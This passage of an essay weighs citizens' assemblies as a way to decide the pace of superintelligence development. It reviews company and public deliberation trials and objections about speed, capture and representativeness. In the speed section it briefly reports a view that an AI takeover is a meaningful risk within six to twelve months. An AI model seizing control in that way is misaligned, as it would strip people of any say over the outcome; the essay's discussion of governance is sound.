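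Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators in, but Landemore and Tang object that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Tang (2026) adds in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that voluntary pledges put whoever stops first at a disadvantage. An assembly chosen by lot has no stake in whether the United States or China leads, so it is a more believable witness than either government. It still couldn't inspect data centres itself, so it would have to rely on inspectors, and China would have to let them in.

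*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August 2026, gives reasons to keep such an assembly's task narrow. In its account, assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it is willing to bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials should act in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers beforehand.

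Under this division, an assembly could decide the maximum risk of extinction that any company may run, but not whether a particular model exceeds it. Setting the pace of AI involves both judgements, and much of the dispute is over the technical one. Two assemblies that agreed on a limit of one in a million would reach opposite decisions about a model if one believed the company's safety report and the other didn't. The assembly would also have to assess this risk in advance, because nobody could review a decision after extinction.

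### What participants in trials could decide

Several organizations have tried large public deliberations, and Landemore cites the companies' trials as proof that her plan can work.

| Trial | Participants | Who set the agenda | Did the results bind anyone? | Did it ask whether to build the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, each testing its own method | OpenAI, then the teams | No | No, it was about how AI should behave |
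| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No | No, it was about a chatbot's principles |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Anthropic | No | No, they were mainly about uses and hopes |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | No | No, it was about harassment in virtual reality |
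| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | A coalition of organizers | No | Not applicable |

OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and told them from the start that their results would not be binding. Many teams found that participants' opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is a reason not to treat a single vote as lasting permission. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

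In Anthropic's experiment, participants voted on possible principles for a chatbot and could add their own, and the company trained a test model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. According to Landemore, the test model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own list. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to its rules for Claude 3. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from some outside experts and from Claude.

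An AI interviewer completed the 81,000 interviews in 70 languages in one week. The participants never talked to each other, so this was not a deliberation, and all of them were already customers. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that online platforms can produce a lot of engagement without giving people real influence.

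Meta's participants did talk to each other in small online groups. The discussions made more of them willing to let platforms record video in members-only virtual spaces to deal with harassment. Meta ran two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on subjects such as how long a chatbot should keep users' data. Meta did not ask them whether it should try to build superintelligence, a goal it has since announced.

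The Global Assembly is the best evidence that people from the whole world can deliberate together. The organizers used a map of population density to pick 100 places at random, and local partners recruited candidates there. The organizers held a second lottery to choose 100 members who together matched the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, many with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. Governments had promised nothing in return, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

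Public bodies have a better claim than companies to run such exercises. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California, a state platform where residents are discussing how AI affects work and society. But the platform's agenda is how to live with AI that companies have already decided to build.

The trials are therefore very weak evidence of whether people accept the risk from superintelligence. They are better evidence of what companies were willing to ask. A company can use almost any answer about which principles a chatbot should follow, but if it asks whether to continue development, people might say no.

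Some proposals would give citizens more power. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes letting assemblies set binding goals and limits for AI. Frazier proposes a more modest council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years and, after three months of training, select three constitutions for AI models. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. The government already has the power to impose this condition, so the plan could start soon. But the council would decide how models behave, not how capable they may become, and nobody outside the United States would have a seat.

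### Speed, capture and ignorance

Ireland's citizens' assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum followed in May 2018. France's climate convention took about nine months. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. On that timetable, an assembly starting today might report too late.

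*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* answers the objection that assemblies are too slow by arguing that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly, and that ten European Citizens' Panels, with about 2,000 members in all, have shown that people can deliberate across a continent. Organizers could also save time by adding AI to the agenda of existing assemblies, one of the designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). But how much this objection matters depends mainly on whether companies keep building in the meantime, which would make a slow assembly useless. If they have to wait, the delay can't cause an extinction, but people could die whom superintelligence would have saved. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a delay of 11 weeks, the length of the Global Assembly, would lead to about 13 million deaths if superintelligence were ready and would have prevented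 them all.

Holding an assembly too soon could also do harm. In *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s concluding that air pollution was important and climate change was a long-term problem. Governments might then have cited that conclusion for decades. The contributor also expects that participants in most countries would not raise AI safety unprompted.

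This makes capture harder to prevent. If organizers leave extinction off the agenda, they may get a report about jobs and privacy, but if they include it, they can be accused of steering. They also choose the experts, and an assembly that hears from Yudkowsky will probably think differently from one that hears from a company's chief scientist. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, which could let companies influence the members. It would be fairer to let supporters and opponents each choose half the witnesses, and to let members call others. Frazier himself warns of "participation washing", where an organization consults people for show. France's president promised to pass on his convention's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members rated its response about 3 out of 10 on average.

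As for ignorance, good evidence shows that ordinary people learn and change their minds when they have time and information. In 2019, researchers at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Among the Republicans, the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Views changed much less in a control group that did not attend. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on superintelligence, so we don't know which way opinions would move. Immigration also differs from superintelligence in that experts can at least describe the present situation.

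The same evidence raises a problem for the idea that an assembly represents the public. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but if they change their minds, their conclusions are no longer what the public thinks. At best, they are what the public would think after the same weeks of study. This is again hypothetical consent, though it is based on the conclusions of real people rather than a theorist's guess. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* questions the idea that people are best represented by others who resemble them, and suggests that this idea particularly suits engineers and those with more selfish motives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* favors studying lasting democratic publics, and how AI might change them, over studying assemblies that meet once and dissolve.

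An assembly's size also affects how well it represents the world. If humanity were evenly split on superintelligence, an assembly of 100 would produce at least 60 votes in favour about 3% of the time by chance. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so the same assembly would have a roughly even chance of including no Kenyans. An assembly of 1,000 would be much more reliable, and its members could still meet in small groups, as Meta's did.

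Ireland partly avoided this difficulty by having a citizens' assembly study abortion in public before the electorate decided. In the assembly, 64% of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters then supported removing the constitutional ban in a referendum. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* likewise recommends using the media to show everyone else the members' "deliberative journey". A global assembly could similarly draft the question and the information for a world referendum, which would be better than leaving either to a company or a government. But the Irish government had the power to hold the vote and carry out the result, and a global assembly has no government to do either.

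The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to have a central place in international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. For now, an assembly attached to the Dialogue could only give advice, and the Dialogue itself can't make decisions.
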